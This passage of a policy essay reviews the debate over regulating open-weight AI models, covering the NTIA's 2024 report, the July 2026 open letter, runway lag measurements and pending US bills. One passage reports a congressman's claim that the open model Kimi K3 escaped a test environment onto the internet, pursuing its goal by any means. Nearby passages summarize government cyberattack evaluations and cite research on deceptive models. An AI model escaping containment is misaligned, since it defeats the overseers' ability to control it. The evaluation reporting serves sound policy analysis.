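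A company's position is stronger evidence of its sincerity when it goes against the company's interests. In July 2026, Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, though he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. His support for chip controls and action against distillation is weaker evidence, because both would slow Anthropic's competitors.

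By then the accusation was much louder. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. PPC Land also relayed an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. Such proposals would be stronger evidence than a motive, but in this account the source did not identify the labs, so the report does not establish whether Amodei's denial was accurate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but noted that restricted access may favour large AI companies. It recommended regulating models by capability and risk instead of by openness alone, which is also how Anthropic describes its testing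 proposal.

### What OpenAI and Meta released later

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. This changed OpenAI's practice more than its principles, since it had already told the NTIA that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open-weight and closed releases. It still kept its strongest models closed.

Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and presented it as an open competitor to the best closed models. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta's comment to the NTIA had also allowed that it might not release every model openly. Anthropic and Meta had sounded far apart in 2024, but by 2025 both were reserving the right to decide model by model whether to release the weights.

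### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models, which Axios identified as the trigger for a new industry campaign. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The list of signatories grew quickly, so counts differ:

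- Fortune (2026) reported 25 on 24 July.
- PPC Land reported 77 on 28 July.
- Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August.
- The version that Microsoft hosted later in August has about 270.

Meta signed at the start, and Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control over their data and tools. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature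 restrictions". They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful copying from closed models.

Amodei accepted much of this, including the targeted approach to distillation. In his reply for Anthropic, he doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders and disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The signatories had made a more cautious claim, that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety, and had not used the word "necessarily". Amodei also opposed a ban, so the two sides were closer than the headlines suggested.

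They differed on when the government should act. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted mandatory tests before release. The two positions are compatible if "demonstrated" includes dangers found in laboratory tests. If it means harm that has already happened, the protections would come too late for the model that caused it, because people would already have copies of its weights.

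OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of how far it had moved from Anthropic's position. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The companies differed more clearly over who should test models, as they had in 2024. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a safety bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

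## What did the NTIA conclude, and how has its judgement held up?

The NTIA advised the president not to restrict open weights for the time being, and to build up the government's ability to notice when a model would justify restrictions. In a fact sheet released the same day as the report, 30 July 2024, the NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available. It was more guarded in the report itself, where it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

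### The three-part test

The NTIA counted a risk of open weights as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that fall outside the executive order's definition.
3. It goes beyond the risk from open-weight models that people can already download.

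The third condition matters only for policies that would restrict weights. Benefits had to pass the same test.

In the exam example, people score 60 with the open model, 46 with the closed model and 40 with a search engine, so the open model meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what is already available. If people already score 58 with an earlier open model, the new one adds only two points, which is little reason to block it. A series of such releases could raise the score from 46 to 90 without any one of them adding much. The NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, but it gave no rule for when small additions become too much.

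The second condition also fits badly with the agency's own findings. The NTIA's firmest conclusion about marginal risk was that open models had worsened the problem of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults more than closed models or older technology had. But a rule for dual-use foundation models would not have covered one of the agency's main examples, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. That model has 860 million parameters, and the NTIA read the order's definition as starting at 10 billion.

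### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave any uplift over what people could find on the internet, but elsewhere in the same passage it called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines unclear. It expected the danger to come from later models, particularly any that were trained on confidential or specially selected data about weapons, or that became much better at multi-step reasoning. It was also concerned about biological design tools, which can produce new information, whereas it thought language models mainly spread what is already known. It noted that somebody using such a tool would still have to turn the design into a weapon.

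On cyberattacks, the agency thought open models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and other ways of deceiving people. It doubted that they would change much else soon, because attackers already had free hacking tools and might not bother to learn new ones. It also noted that the state-backed hackers OpenAI had described used closed models, which suggested that such people might do so even when open ones were available. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it quickly became outdated. GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, which is a very different capability from writing convincing phishing emails.

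The NTIA dealt with the executive order's third example, a model that evades human control, mainly in an endnote. It called the risk speculative, partly because AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, could not yet do complex or open-ended work. That reason no longer holds. In July 2026 the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the open-weight model Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

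An incident the following month came closer to a model escaping control than the earlier attack, which was carried out on instruction. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment and onto the open internet. The researcher who reported it said that the model pursued its goal by any means necessary and had no guardrails. One escape from a test does not show that people would be unable to stop such a model, but the subject now needs fuller discussion than an endnote.

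### Restrict, monitor or promote

The NTIA weighed three policies. The first was to restrict the availability of weights, for example through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged releases. Restrictions might keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rival governments. But they would slow safety research, could drive developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing equivalent models. Some respondents argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

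The second policy was to monitor models and prepare to respond. This would give the government more time and allow narrower measures later, but it would require government staff and create paperwork for companies. The third was to leave the market alone, or to promote openness with subsidies and public purchasing. That would burden developers least, but it would leave the government less able to understand or respond to a new danger.

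The agency chose monitoring, with some subsidies for openness alongside. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so much of its plan was about creating that capacity:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should fund research, standardise audits of models and, where it had the authority, compel them. For each risk it should keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses.
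2. **Evaluate the evidence.** Officials should compare the indicators with the thresholds and track how long open models take to match closed ones. They should also look beyond size when deciding which models deserve attention, since Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small for the order's definition but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.
3. **Act.** If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to a model. It could also act elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

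In an appendix, the NTIA gave the example of a weapon that people might make with a model's help. The two indicators are how much education they would need, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If making it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government could choose not to act.

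The agency stressed that this was only an illustration, but it would guide a decision better than the three-part test because officials would choose the thresholds in advance. It is also closer to Anthropic's approach than the rest of the report is, because it mostly concerns what a person can do with a model rather than how that model compares with others.

### Evidence that may come too late

The NTIA admitted the main weakness of its plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after" developers had released models with the dangerous capability. By then, it would be too late for a restriction on those models' weights to work.

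The NTIA's partial solution was to use closed models as an early warning. Open models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed model within months or years, and the agency called this interval the "policymaking runway". It therefore wanted audits of the leading closed models. Although its report is best known for opposing restrictions, the agency also asked the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are published.

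The early warning works only if a closed model reaches each dangerous capability first and officials can test that model, agree on what the result means and act before an open model catches up. It will also miss dangers that arise when other people later add to an open model, as happened with the biological model Evo.

### Where the report agrees with Anthropic

Most of this is compatible with Anthropic's post of March 2024. Anthropic and the NTIA were both more concerned about future models than existing ones, and neither ruled out the government requiring testing.

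The NTIA and Anthropic differed on what should happen while the evidence is unclear. Under the NTIA's plan, developers could publish a model unless the government had significant evidence against it. Anthropic wanted the independent tests done before publication. The NTIA also gave more weight to the benefits of openness, and expected that the best way to reduce a risk would often involve something other than the model, as OpenAI and the Stanford and Princeton group had argued.

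The report does not refer to a comment from Anthropic in its main text or its 286 endnotes, although it quotes or cites comments from OpenAI, Meta, Google and many smaller organisations. It does cite other work by Anthropic, including *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper on deceptive behaviour that persists through safety training, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as an example of the frameworks that developers had already written for managing risk. These citations are not evidence that Anthropic's submission influenced the report, and several other respondents also held the views that the submission and the report share.

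### How long is the runway now?

Respondents in 2024 gave the NTIA very different estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a health technology company, estimated six months to a year, and Meta said no general estimate was possible.

Most lags measured in 2026 are shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open model, from June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber skills. CAISI (2026) had found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The table also includes results from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

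| Open-weight model | Skills | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |

The tests differ, so the table does not show a trend. AISI did use one set of cyber evaluations over time, and it estimated a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. Every lag in the table is shorter than the 270 days that Biden allowed for the consultation and report. The NTIA chose a useful indicator, but a government that needs nine months to study a question will be too late to use it. Testing closed models before their release would give the government somewhat more time.

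Open models can catch up with an earlier closed model quickly and still trail the best current ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier closed model, but by then the leading models had improved. On a separate index it was still 11 to 12 points behind them, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Public tests can also make a model look better than it is. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but on a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, CAISI gave it 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

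The July results for Kimi K3 show a similar gap in cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The strongest models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

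These comparisons may understate the marginal risk, however. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a hacker may get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest Llama 2. Few people can run a model that large at home, so the authorities can do some monitoring through data centres, at least until smaller models become as capable.

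### Evidence on uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Both attempted tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, but it does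 not rule out that AI doubles novices' success rate.

The result supports what the NTIA wrote about biology in 2024, because the models in the trial were a year newer and still made no clear difference. It is weaker evidence about open models today. The researchers compared AI with the internet, so they measured the uplift from AI, not the marginal contribution of open weights. Given the lags in the table, open models would also have caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 by early 2026, and they have improved since.

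Much of the evidence on newer models comes from the developers' own assessments. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that its more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

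Both models are closed, so these ratings are an early warning of the kind the NTIA wanted. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If the lags in the table hold, an open model of similar general ability would follow between December 2026 and May 2027. It might be weaker in biology, for instance if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Anthropic's ratings are judgements about what precautions to take, and do not measure how many more people could make a weapon.

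There is less evidence about open models themselves. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

### What became of the monitoring plan?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA published its report. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration moved towards the NTIA's third option and promoted openness. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights and asked the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

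Some monitoring survived at the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed CAISI. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI systems and the security risks of using them. It has tested several leading open models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and the DeepSeek and Z.ai models in the table. This covers part of what the NTIA proposed, including measuring the runway. But the purpose has shifted towards competition with China, and CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no thresholds or proposed responses.

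UK AISI and CAISI published their test results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. For once the government had test results before the release, but it lacked a public threshold to compare them with and had no authority over a Chinese developer. In 2024 the NTIA worried that rival countries would build on American open models. By mid-2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, which makes the NTIA's argument that restrictions depend on international agreement more important.

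CAISI has also been unstable. Khanna wrote in August 2026 that the administration had ousted one head in April after four days, and that the next had resigned in July after three months. He also cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments of models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and the claim about blocked assessments is harder to check than the departures.

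The government has not restricted open weights. It debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Congress may yet go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Any of them would provide much of the power to act that the NTIA's plan needed.

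The proposals vary in strictness. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, reversing the NTIA's default of allowing release until there is evidence of danger. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

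None of these was law in early December 2026, and any of them would need Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take 18 months to take effect. If open models keep trailing closed ones by about as much as they have recently, they will match today's best closed models well before then.
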